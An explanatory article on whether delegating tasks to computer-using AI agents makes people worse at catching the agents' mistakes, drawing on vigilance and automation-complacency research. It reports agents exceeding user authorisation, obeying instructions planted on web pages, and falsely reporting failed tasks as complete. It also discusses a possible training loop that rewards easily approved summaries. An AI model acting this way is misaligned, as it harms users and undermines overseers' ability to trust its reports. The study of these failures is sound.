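# Does describing a task to a computer-using agent make people worse at noticing its mistakes?

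## What computer-using agents do and what their users have to notice

A computer-using agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface, by clicking, typing and scrolling, to reach a goal a person has stated in words. It uses the same windows, menus and web pages that people use, so a shop or a railway does not have to build anything special for it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a phone user who asks an agent to propose some meeting dates by email, which the agent does through simulated touches on the screen. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer models that can do this.

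In delegation by description, the user states the result they want and leaves the steps to the agent. It replaces direct manipulation, in which people do the task themselves by acting on visible objects on the screen and seeing each effect. The user's role becomes what engineers call supervisory control, which means setting goals for an automatic system, watching it and stepping in when necessary. People in this role may notice fewer problems than people who do the task themselves, and whether they do depends partly on what they can see of the agent's work.

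### How an agent carries out an instruction

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the loop in which a computer-using agent works. The developer's program sends the user's request to the model, which replies with an action, such as taking a screenshot or left-clicking at a pair of screen coordinates. The program performs the action on a desktop and sends back the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. The loop repeats without any input from the user until the model replies in ordinary text instead of calling for another action. Google's *Computer use* and OpenAI's *Computer use* describe essentially the same loop.

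The basic loop ends when the model stops outputting actions, whether or not the task is complete. It doesn't include an independent check of the page, though developers can add one, and some of OpenAI's sample programs do so before they print a success message. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had worked without looking at the result.

Agents can now also take several actions in one step. Claude can return a batch of actions in a single reply, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. Only the screenshot has to produce an image; for the click, the program can just send back "OK". Anthropic tells developers who want human approval to ask for it before each action in the batch, since one batch can carry out a whole multistep operation. For GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, OpenAI recommends letting the model write short scripts, which can combine many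 actions, loops and conditions in one call. With either method, there may be no picture of some of the screens along the way, even for the agent.

Watching an agent live is hard because its actions can be too quick to follow and whole jobs can be too long to sit through. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that Astra fills out forms and moves across web pages "often at superhuman speed", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a time of roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a collection of lengthy desktop tasks.

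Most users will not watch the agent continuously. The product may instead offer an action log, which records the agent's steps, reasons and screenshots. It may also include confirmation steps, in which the agent pauses to ask the user to approve an action or a plan. The agent nearly always gives a final report, a few lines on what it did.

### Two tickets for Friday

Suppose a user asks an agent for two train tickets to Edinburgh on Friday. The agent opens the railway's website, finds a Friday train, picks a non-refundable fare and enters two passengers. The payment page has a box for travel insurance, which the site has already ticked. The agent leaves it ticked, pays, and reports that it has booked two tickets for Friday.

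If the user had made this booking by hand, the fares page would have shown the refundable and non-refundable tickets side by side and required a choice. The insurance would have appeared as a ticked box and again as a line in the total. The user might still have missed the insurance, because many customers scroll past such boxes, which is why sites tick them in advance. But the information would at least have been in front of the user when it mattered.

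When the user delegates the task, the same information appears on a screen they may not be watching. Both problems are silent defects, meaning that they trigger no error message or failed check, so the user must look for them. The original instruction doesn't help much, because it mentioned neither refunds nor insurance. People leave most of what they want out of a description, and they work out some of it only when a page makes them choose.

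### Four kinds of misbehaviour

Here, "misbehaviour" means any agent action or report that departs from what the user asked for or permitted, regardless of intent. This section separates four kinds because they leave different traces.

| Kind | In the train booking | What the user could see |
|---|---|---|
| Error: the agent attempts the task and gets it wrong | It books Saturday, or never presses the last button | A wrong date on the ticket, or a confirmation email that never arrives |
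| Overreach: the agent does something that the user did not ask for or permit | It buys insurance, or saves the user's card to the account | An extra charge or a changed setting, often where the user has no reason to look |
| Manipulation by the page: design or text on the page steers the agent | It accepts the pre-ticked box, or obeys hidden text that recommends first class | The lure, if a screenshot happens to show it; afterwards, only the result |
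| False report: the agent's account departs from what happened | It reports a flexible fare, or a booking that never went through | Nothing in the report itself; the user has to compare it with the log, the website or the inbox |

These kinds of mistake overlap. The insurance counts as overreach because the user didn't authorise it, and as manipulation because of what caused it. Whether a user would call the non-refundable fare a sensible saving or an error depends on how certain they are to travel. The report of success is accurate but misleads by what it omits.

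### How often agents misbehave

We can't tell from current research how likely Friday's booking is to go wrong. The available rates come mostly from tests that measure different things, and many of those tests use tasks their designers picked because agents struggle with them.

Plain errors have become uncommon on short tasks. On Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of a standard set of desktop tasks in August, and the best agent system completed 90.2%. Agents fail more often on long tasks. *OSWorld2.0* (2026), which introduced a set of longer tasks, found that the best model of the time fully completed only 20.6% of them. Steel.dev's leaderboard now lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7%, on a modified version of the tasks and grading. The same run scored 77.9% with partial credit. That gap is a problem for supervisors, because a job that is mostly right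 looks a lot like a finished one. In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents as an aid for blind users, an agent told to save a Word document as a PDF found the export option and selected PDF, but never clicked the final Save button.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of overreach. The researchers collected 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, turned them into 286 tasks, and ran each task with four models in a range of setups. For each task, they specified in advance which actions would exceed the user's permission. Agents took at least one such action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across setups.

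Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorisation in one of them. That seems too strong, because every task was based on a known lapse and put the agent under some pressure to repeat it. The agents also worked through software tools and a terminal, not by clicking on screens. On the other hand, the count may be too low, since it misses any overreach that the researchers had not listed beforehand. Two of their comparisons probably apply more widely than the overall rate. Among runs that completed the task, 19.1% involved overreach, almost exactly the overall figure, so users can't tell from a finished job whether the agent stayed within bounds. In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures produced more overreach than malicious instructions planted in the environment (23.5% against 17.6%), so a user who guards only against attackers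 is watching for the less common cause.

Rates also change quickly from one model to the next. OpenAI has an internal safety benchmark for computer use, made up of tasks it chose to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in 22.0% of cases, Claude Fable 5.1 in 9.5% and GPT-6 Astra in 2.4%, all without the extra protections that OpenAI's products normally add. GPT-5.6 Sol scored worst here, but one of its setups scored best in the study by Zhang and colleagues, so the choice of tasks evidently matters about as much as the choice of model.

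An older, much higher figure still circulates from *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested for "blind goal-directedness", a tendency to pursue the user's goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. Averaged over nine models, agents showed this tendency in 80.8% of 90 tasks and completed the unwanted action in 41.3%. These percentages are a poor guide to agents at the end of 2026, because the models dated from 2025 or earlier (GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, for example) and the researchers had refined the tasks until they reliably drew out the behaviour. The paper's list of failures is more relevant now. It includes agents overlooking pre-set options such as subscriptions, which is the same kind of mistake as missing the insurance box.

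A web page can manipulate an agent in two ways. It can contain planted instructions, and Anthropic warns that Claude will sometimes follow commands on a page even when they conflict with the user's. It can also use dark patterns, which are designs that push visitors towards choices that suit the site. These don't require a hacker, and they worked on human shoppers long before agents existed. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested six agents on 16 types of dark pattern. *SusBench* (2025) comes closest to the train booking. It added a protection plan to shopping pages, with the $19.99 option already selected and "No protection plan" at the bottom of the list.

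Agents often report success on tasks they have failed. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) altered websites in ways a competent person could work around, and found that 54% to 85% of the runs that six browser agents declared finished had failed. In *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026), which tested agents working in parallel, the agents claimed success on 111 of the 125 tasks they failed.

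### Four names for poor watching

Research on automation, much of it older than these agents, provides terms for the ways supervision goes wrong. People often use these terms as if they meant the same thing.

The vigilance decrement is the decline in detection of rare signals over a single stretch of watching for them. Automation complacency means checking an automatic system less than its real failure rate warrants, and missing failures as a result. Someone who rarely checks a system that almost never fails is therefore not complacent. Automation bias is the habit of accepting the machine's output in place of one's own search and judgement, as when a user reads that the Friday tickets are booked and files the confirmation email without noticing that it is for Saturday. The out-of-the-loop problem is slower or poorer detection and takeover by people who have been monitoring a process rather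 than controlling it. For example, a user who has to step in at the payment page may not know which fares the agent passed over.

Booking a train with an agent takes a few minutes, which leaves little time for a vigilance decrement to set in, but complacency could build up over fifty bookings that all went well. Both could occur during a 40-minute spreadsheet job.

### Three questions that often get merged

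The question "Are people bad at supervising agents?" can mean at least three things, and people regularly use evidence on one of them to answer another.

**Do supervisors notice less than they would if they were doing the task?** Answering this requires a second group of people who do the same task by hand and meet the same trap. It isn't enough to show that supervisors miss half of an agent's errors, because people miss things in their own work too. In a study by Yin and colleagues, human participants doing web tasks themselves failed 23.6% of them at the first attempt on normal websites and 33.6% on altered ones. The comparison also has to measure how well people tell bad actions from good ones, since a supervisor who objects to everything will catch every fault.

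**Does noticing decline with time and repeated success?** Answering this requires comparing the same people early and late. Supervisors might at first notice mistakes as well as someone doing the task, then get worse over weeks of clean results, or they might notice poorly from the start and stay that way. A one-hour experiment full of errors can't distinguish these possibilities because it leaves out the long run of success that is supposed to cause the decline.

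Whether supervisors notice enough of an agent's mistakes depends on how often the agent errs and how much harm the errors do, as well as on the share they catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user making 100 bookings by hand initially overlooks the insurance box 20 times and catches half of these before paying, which leaves ten unwanted policies. An agent leaves the box ticked five times in 100, and its supervisor catches one, which leaves four. The supervisor catches a smaller share of the mistakes (a fifth rather than half) but ends up with fewer unwanted policies. If the agent had left the box ticked 30 times, the same rate of noticing would have left 24. Four unwanted policies are a nuisance, but the same rate of noticing could be disastrous if the errors were payments to the wrong bank account.

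## Why supervising could be harder than doing, and why it might not be

Theories about how well people supervise machines mostly come from power stations, chemical plants and aircraft, where computers did much of the moment-to-moment control by the early 1980s. The engineers and psychologists who studied these workplaces expected supervisors to miss things. Some of their reasons also apply to a person booking a train through an agent, but others depend on conditions that don't exist when booking a train.

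### The supervisor's job

Sheridan and Hennessy's *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (1984) compares supervisory control to running an office. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and then summarize what happened. Similarly, the human supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the result. In the train booking, the user plans the trip and types a sentence. They might then glance at the log, stop the agent before it pays, or write a more careful sentence next time.

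Sheridan and Hennessy accept that a supervisor can't be aware of everything at once. This is partly the purpose of supervising, since a manager who followed every action of the staff might as well do the work. They want the system to compensate by giving the supervisor only the information a decision needs and by raising an alert when something fails. But an alert only helps with faults the machine can recognise, and an agent that could recognise the ticked insurance box as a problem would probably have unticked it.

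They also point out that people act on how trustworthy a system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. A distrustful operator wastes time rechecking everything. Operators can also trust a system too much. Sheridan and Hennessy mention a 1982 study in which fairly inexperienced operators handed a task to a computer despite evidence that they could do it better and faster themselves.

### Easy to ask for, hard to check

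*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes two gaps between a person and a computer. The gulf of execution lies between what the person wants and the commands the machine accepts. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the machine displays and what the person needs to know to judge whether they have reached their goal. For example, someone who wants to control how fast water rises in a tank, but has only a gauge of the current level, must work out the rate in their head from repeated readings. A dial that showed the rate would narrow the gulf of evaluation.

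An agent nearly closes the gulf of execution, because a request like "two tickets to Edinburgh on Friday" is about how the user already thinks of the task. Its effect on the gulf of evaluation is less obvious. Hutchins and colleagues measured both gulfs by mental effort, and the agent's final report, "two tickets booked for Friday", takes little effort to compare with the request, partly because it leaves out the fare conditions and the insurance. Their theory explains why some software feels direct, but a report can feel direct and still mislead the user about what happened.

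The paper also contrasts two styles of interface. In a conversation, the user and the system exchange words about a world the user can't see. In a "model world", the user acts on visible objects and watches them change. A computer-using agent combines the two, since the user has the conversation while the agent works in the model world.

### Shneiderman against Maes

Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes argued about delegation at two conferences in 1997. Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation", and Maes built early software agents at the MIT Media Laboratory. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) prints excerpts from these debates.

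Shneiderman wanted software to show people as much as possible and let them act in small, reversible steps, so they could take responsibility for the outcome. One of his examples was a chart of 4,700 young offenders, plotted by age and how many days the authorities took to decide on a treatment plan. Strange lines ran across it, and his team suspected a bug. They clicked on the lines and found young people from one county, all brought in on the same day for possessing narcotics. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything the eye picks up in a tenth of a second.

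In *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), he also doubted that vague statements of goals would usually work. That doubt holds up less well for short tasks, since agents now complete most of them. The point about the chart is still relevant because it concerns what the user learns, and a user who never sees the screen can only find out about the things they thought to ask for.

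Maes replied that people have too much to do and will have to delegate to software, as they already do to students and assistants. She said that even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she still wouldn't fix it. She granted that she would never learn about cars this way, but she didn't mind giving up control over the details as long as the job was done more or less satisfactorily and saved her time.

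The car example works well for faults the owner will notice, such as an engine that won't start, but less well when a mechanic replaces a part that was fine. Maes's argument is therefore strongest when people can judge the work by its outcome, and much of the misbehaviour in the train booking doesn't show in the outcome.

Shneiderman later added a story about his own autofocus camera, which Maes had suggested was a sort of agent. A colleague photographed one of the debates by simply pointing the camera at the stage, and it focused on the poster behind the speakers. Almost all the pictures were blurred, which Shneiderman discovered only when he went through the slides. Someone focusing by hand would have had to look at the speakers' faces.

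### Three routes to a missed mistake

These arguments suggest three reasons a supervisor might miss misbehaviour they would have caught while doing the task. They may never see the screen where it happens, see it but pay less attention, or no longer know enough to judge it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on industrial process control, discusses all three.

People who don't see the screen may miss an agent's mistakes simply because the mistakes are out of view. Bainbridge adds that automation can hide a problem by compensating for it, so that nobody notices the trend until it is out of control. She concludes that automatic systems should fail obviously. An agent that finds the 10:00 train sold out and books the 14:00 without saying so hides the problem, because the result looks like a booking in which nothing went wrong.

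Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. Sharpe (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argues that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible. That may be true, but people doing a task by hand don't attend perfectly either. Bainbridge also predicts that operators will stop monitoring effectively once the automation has worked acceptably for a long time. This prediction matters more for short jobs, and later experiments on complacency tested it. She doubts that forcing operators to look would help much. Plants often made them keep a written log, but she observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

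Judging an action requires some knowledge of the current situation. Operators of manual plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. When an agent interrupts a user at the payment page, the user has had no such preparation. Sellen and Horvitz (2023), in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, raise the same concern about AI assistants, citing China Airlines Flight 006 in 1985. Its crew relied on the autopilot during an engine failure, which contributed to the pilot's disorientation, and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet.

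Judgement also requires general knowledge, which people acquire by using it and lose when they stop. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. Agents may now depend on their users' past experience in a similar way. Most of these users have bought train tickets by hand and know that websites pre-tick boxes, but someone who had only ever bought tickets through an agent might not know this.

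The comparison with industrial plants is imperfect. Bainbridge calls the monitor's job impossible because the computer is there to make decisions that the operator can't make as well or as fast, so the operator can judge only whether those decisions look acceptable. In the train booking, the user is still the best judge of whether a refundable fare is worth the money. A web page also usually waits while the user thinks, unlike a chemical reaction. But plant operators had training, alarms designed for known faults, and a job that consisted of watching.

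### Objecting less without becoming less able

A supervisor may catch fewer bad actions because they have become worse at recognising them or because they have become less willing to flag them. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in research on monitoring, measures the two separately.

The theory treats each action as giving the user some level of suspicion. Bad actions look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, so the user needs a cut-off above which they object. That cut-off is the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion for bad actions and for good ones, measured in standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, then

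d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

Suppose an agent performs 1,000 actions, five of them bad. A wary user flags 80% of the bad actions and 5% of the good ones, so they catch four bad actions and raise about 50 false alarms. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell good actions from bad, is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), which is 0.842 − (−1.645), or about 2.487. If they get tired of false alarms and raise their cut-off until they flag only 0.5% of good actions, z(hit rate) becomes 2.487 − 2.576, or −0.089, which is a hit rate of about 46%. They now catch two or three of the five bad actions, though their sensitivity hasn't changed.

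| User | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Bad actions caught, of 5 | False alarms, of 995 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wary | 80% | 5% | 4 | about 50 | 2.49 |
| Equally able, slower to object | 46% | 0.5% | 2.3 on average | about 5 | 2.49 |
| Less able | 46% | 5% | 2.3 on average | about 50 | 1.56 |

The last two users would look the same in an experiment that reported only hit rates, but they need different help. A warning about what is at stake might prompt the first to object sooner, whereas the less able user needs better information or more knowledge.

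Objecting less readily can also be the better policy. The wary user objects about 54 times and is right four times. With a higher cut-off, the same user objects about seven times and is right in roughly a third of cases. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, the wary cut-off is best if missing a bad action is about 73 times as bad as objecting needlessly, and the higher cut-off is best if it is about seven times as bad. The higher cut-off might suit restaurant reservations, but it would be a bad way to supervise bank transfers.

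### When a check isn't worth making

So far the user has looked at every action. In practice, looking takes time, and a check is worth making only if

chance of a fault × loss from the fault × chance that the check reveals it > cost of the check.

If one action in 200 is bad, as above, each bad action loses $100, and a check has an even chance of revealing the fault in time to prevent the loss, then checking an action saves an average of $0.25 (1/200 × $100 × 0.5). That is worth 30 seconds to someone who values their time at $30 an hour. If it takes two minutes to open the log and find the right screenshot, the check costs four times what it saves. With an agent ten times as reliable, only three seconds of checking would be worthwhile, while a possible loss of $10,000 would justify 50 minutes.

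Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki use similar reasoning to object to the whole idea of complacency. In a passage from 2000 quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they complain that calling behaviour complacent amounts to blaming the operator for failing to detect signals. Someone with several things to watch has to divide their attention, and even if they divide it as well as anyone could, they may miss a failure in the part that rarely fails. On this view, a missed failure doesn't prove complacency by itself. Researchers have to work out how often an ideal supervisor would check, then show that real people check less.

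*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* took up that challenge for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. The model assigned penalties to how people divided their attention, and people who used constantly reliable automation had higher penalties. But the model's best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas in the calculation above a more reliable agent needs fewer checks. The ideal strategy clearly depends a lot on which penalties the modeller includes.

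Moray and Inagaki's objection seems right about blame, but it is less reassuring about the outcome, because users rarely know the numbers they would need to decide rationally when to check. They estimate the chance of a fault from the faults they notice, and they don't notice most silent defects. If a user notices one fault in five, an agent that errs once in 200 actions will seem to err once in 1,000. The apparent value of a check then falls from 25 cents to 5 cents, which is worth six seconds of the user's time, so a user who reasons correctly from their own experience still checks too little.

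### How supervision could wear away

The most worrying version of the theory is that supervising makes people worse supervisors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in their August position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that "oversight degrades the overseer."

Their argument starts with the need for someone to judge a flexible agent's actions as they happen, because nobody can list in advance everything it might do and test for it before release. That person is usually the user, who is also trying to get their own work done. The agent produces plans, reasons and results faster than anyone can review them, and it keeps asking for permission. The user starts to approve requests quickly, based on how they sound. This gives them less practice at the skills needed for supervision, such as looking for evidence and asking awkward questions, so the next approval is easier to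 give and more likely to be wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues add that training can create a feedback loop. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how users respond to them. If a tired user approves a plan because it reads fluently, and the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries encourage quicker approvals, which go back into training. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval is easier to measure than whether an action was correct and well checked.

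The calculation about checking strengthens this argument because it includes only the fault that a check might reveal today. It omits what the user would have learned from looking and what the developer would have learned from a well-founded objection. Each skipped check could therefore be sensible by that calculation, as Moray and Inagaki would insist, yet a year of skipped checks could leave the user unable to supervise.

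One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues respond that users evaluate a search engine's results but have to authorise an agent's actions, and that following a plan as it unfolds is much harder than judging a document. They partly agree with critics who expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem, but point out that logs help only people with the attention and knowledge to read them.

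The evidence for the individual steps is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment, and much of the evidence they cite on declining skills comes from other uses of AI, such as chatbots and essay writing. It is unclear whether overseeing agents has the same effect.

The feedback loop is the most speculative part, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". It depends on developers treating approvals as a good measure of success, but some also test for misbehaviour directly, as OpenAI does with its internal benchmark. Mitchell and colleagues note that training is shifting from human feedback towards feedback from AI, which also worries them because people lose a way to correct the models. But this shift also weakens the loop, because careless approvals can't distort a model that isn't trained on them.

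### What delegation frees people to do

Doing a task by hand uses up attention. A person typing passengers' names and comparing departure times may not stop to ask whether Friday is the right day to travel. If an agent does the typing, the user can spend a minute on that question. Hutchins and colleagues, who were sympathetic to direct manipulation, thought that a script was usually better for repetitive work, and that working by hand makes the user responsible for all the precision. Someone renaming 300 files by hand will probably make a few slips, but if they state the rule instead, they can check it and then look at a sample of the results.

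A good description also gives the user something to check the result against. Kasbah, one of the systems Maes presented, let people create agents to trade second-hand goods for them. In her example, a seller tells an agent to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9 and sell it within two months. The seller can tell at a glance from the price and the date whether the agent kept to its limits, without following the haggling. In terms of the earlier calculation, the check takes almost no effort and is nearly certain to reveal a fault.

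Doing the task may also do less to help people notice mistakes than its defenders assume. Bainbridge remarks in passing that manual operators notice odd behaviour in the variables they are using, but may be just as poor as people who only monitor at noticing changes in other variables. Practice narrows their attention further. Hutchins and colleagues quote an expert user of a text editor who thinks "delete that word" and finds that their fingers have typed the command. A commuter who buys the same ticket every Monday may look at the payment page about as closely as someone who has delegated the purchase.

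The attention that delegation frees helps people notice mistakes only if they spend it on supervision. Maes wanted agents so that people could do other things, and presumably most people will. Even a user who stays at the screen may not have much attention to spare. Young and Stanton propose in *Attention and automation* that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when the workload falls, so an easier job wouldn't leave extra attention for watching. Supervising conscientiously can also add work. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators made all the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer's.

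Still, as with the unwanted insurance policies, a more reliable agent can offset weaker supervision. When the hit rate in the signal-detection example falls from 80% to 46%, the share of bad actions the user misses rises about 2.7-fold, from 20% to 54%. An agent that made less than 37% as many mistakes would more than make up for that, provided the remaining mistakes were no more serious. Improvements of that size happen, for example between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's benchmark.

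If both sides are partly right, the effect of delegation should vary with the kind of mistake. Supervisors should do fairly well when the result contradicts their request, such as a ticket for the wrong day, because they can compare the two. They should do worst on details they would have thought about only after seeing them on a page, such as insurance and refund terms.

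## Laboratory studies of people monitoring automation

Research on how well people watch for rare events began with radar. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of the field, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth in 1943 to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory, and psychologists have run versions of his experiments ever since. Some of these experiments test people who watch for a long time, and others test people who watch a machine while also doing something else, which is closer to how most people will use an agent.

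### Long watches and rare targets

In Mackworth's clock test, participants watched a clock-like device that moved in single steps and had to report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, a decline known as the vigilance decrement. Shorter spells of watching, breaks and feedback on performance reduced the decline, as did amphetamines in the short term.

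Until 1963, researchers described the vigilance decrement simply as missing more targets as time went on, according to *The vigilance decrement*, a review of the first 75 years of research on it. That description doesn't distinguish between people becoming less able to detect targets (a loss of sensitivity) and becoming less willing to report them (a change of criterion).

People also miss things more often when those things are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures of overlapping objects, similar to X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. The searchers decided when to give up on a picture, and they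 gave up sooner when tools were rare.

Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggested that rarity mainly changes the criterion. If only the criterion changed here, the rise in misses corresponds to a shift of about 0.95 standard deviations. The wary user and the equally able but less suspicious one in the earlier signal-detection example differed by almost exactly that much, so the example wasn't extreme.

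The low-prevalence effect implies that people will catch a smaller share of an agent's mistakes as the agent improves, but the number they miss can still fall. In 1,000 pictures, Wolfe's searchers would have missed about 35 tools when tools were common and three when they were rare.

### Drivers with nothing to steer

Vigilance researchers have begun studying partly automated cars, because the driver has to watch the road for hazards that the car can't detect. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton put people in a simulated car that drove itself for 40 minutes. Participants detected fewer hazards as the drive went on, and they reacted more slowly to those they did detect. They also found monitoring the road demanding and stressful, which suggests that they hadn't simply relaxed and stopped caring.

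Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes a follow-up with 60 licensed drivers. The simulated car travelled at 60 miles an hour along a straight, foggy road and passed a stopped vehicle every two or four seconds. About one vehicle in 19 stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane, and drivers had to press a button when they saw one. Accuracy dropped by 7 to 21 percent over 40 minutes, with most of the drop between the first ten minutes and the second. Even at the start, the success rate was about 88 percent at best.

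The drivers' false alarms fell during the drive along with their hits, which suggests that they became more reluctant to respond, though they may also have become less able to tell targets from non-targets. The task was also much more demanding than supervising an agent on a railway website. Each vehicle was visible for about a third of a second, and a driver on the faster version saw 1,200 of them.

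Researchers disagree about why the decline happens. In the follow-up, drivers did worse when vehicles came faster and when they couldn't predict which side of the road the next one would be on. The experimenters took this as evidence of overload, meaning that watching uses up attention faster than people can restore it. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, instead attribute the decline to monotonous drives that require so little attention that people's minds wander. The disagreement matters in practice because it affects whether supervisors should be given less to do or more. Making a fast task harder doesn't show what happens in a slow one, and a user watching an agent fill in a spreadsheet could be overloaded if they try to follow each action or underloaded if they sit passively.

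None of these results compares supervisors with people doing the task. Greenlee's group later made that comparison by having participants look for dangerously stopped vehicles while driving either manually or with partial automation. The manual drivers' performance didn't change over time. The drivers using automation raised more false alarms and became worse at telling hazards from harmless vehicles, which is a loss of sensitivity and not just a change of criterion. Biondi and colleagues (2023) also found a steeper decline with automation.

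This is some of the most direct laboratory evidence that handing over the controls can itself make people notice less. The manual drivers had more to do and still performed better, which counts against the hope that people will use their freed attention to supervise. One possible reason is that steering makes people look at the road. Similarly, someone buying a ticket by hand has to look at the payment page to find the button, whether or not they are thinking about insurance.

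### Watching while doing something else

The best-known experiments on complacency come from aviation research, where the supervisor usually has other work. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, describes an early experiment by Thackray and Touchstone in 1989 that did not find the expected effect. Participants did a simulated air traffic control task, some of them with an automated aid that gave advice on avoiding collisions. The aid failed once early and once late in a two-hour session. If reliable performance makes people complacent, they should have handled the late failure worse, but they were slow to respond to the first failure and quicker with the second.

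The first failure may have warned the participants. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had another explanation. They thought the session was too short and, more importantly, that the participants had only one thing to monitor. Incident reports from pilots suggested that complacency developed when people were doing several jobs at once.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how well people catch automation failures in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, with 40 people across two experiments. Participants used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They kept a target on course by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems and dealt with malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

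The experimenters varied how reliable the routine was. It dealt with a constant 87.5% of malfunctions for one group and a constant 56.25% for another. For a third group, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the two groups with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than the third group. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability.

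That last result is the main reason to treat complacency and the vigilance decrement as different problems. Complacency comes from dividing attention between the machine and other tasks, whereas the vigilance decrement comes from sustained watching, and Mackworth's participants showed it although they had nothing else to do. Someone whose vigilance has declined needs a break, but a complacent person may instead need to put the other work down for a moment. A person who returns to the agent's window after half an hour of email is in a sense fresh, because they haven't been watching at all.

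In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman arranged for the automation to fail just once. More people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of the session than when it came in the last ten. A single failure is more realistic than repeated failures because participants have no earlier failure to learn from. But time at the task and trust built up by a clean record increase together in this design, so it can't separate their effects.

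Putting the automation where people can see it does not seem to be enough either. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman suspected that participants were neglecting the system gauges because of their position on the screen, so in 1997 they moved the gauges to the centre. People still monitored poorly when reliability was constant at 87.5%, and they again did better when it varied. A product that shows the agent's browser in the middle of the user's screen might therefore help less than its designers expect.

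### What counts as complacency

Prinzel observes that researchers agree complacency is a serious problem but agree little on what it is or how to measure it. For example, Earl Wiener, who called for experiments on the subject in 1981, gave an early definition of it as "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion." The 1976 coding manual for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports from pilots and others, defined it as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state."

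Wiener's definition of complacency includes people who have good reason to be unsuspicious. The manual's definition excludes them, but it requires someone to decide which assumptions are justified. Parasuraman and colleagues measured how well people detected failures, which doesn't quite match either definition. Their measure is also open to Moray and Inagaki's objection that even an ideal supervisor misses some failures.

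The 1993 results partly answer that objection. The two groups with constant reliability did about equally badly, although one monitored a routine that missed seven malfunctions in sixteen and the other a routine that missed one in eight. A sensible supervisor would check the less reliable routine more often and should then catch a larger share of its failures. The group with changing reliability did better than both, though its routine's average reliability, about 72%, was between theirs. So the number of failures can't by itself explain how well each group caught them.

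However, if a machine's reliability keeps changing, what the supervisor learned ten minutes ago may be out of date, so extra checking is reasonable. The groups were also small, so the experiment could have missed a real difference between the two constant reliability levels. It does show that people check less, or less well, when a machine behaves consistently. Whether they check too little depends on the drawbacks and benefits that participants were supposed to weigh, and a flight simulation on a personal computer doesn't establish how much harm an unnoticed malfunction would do.

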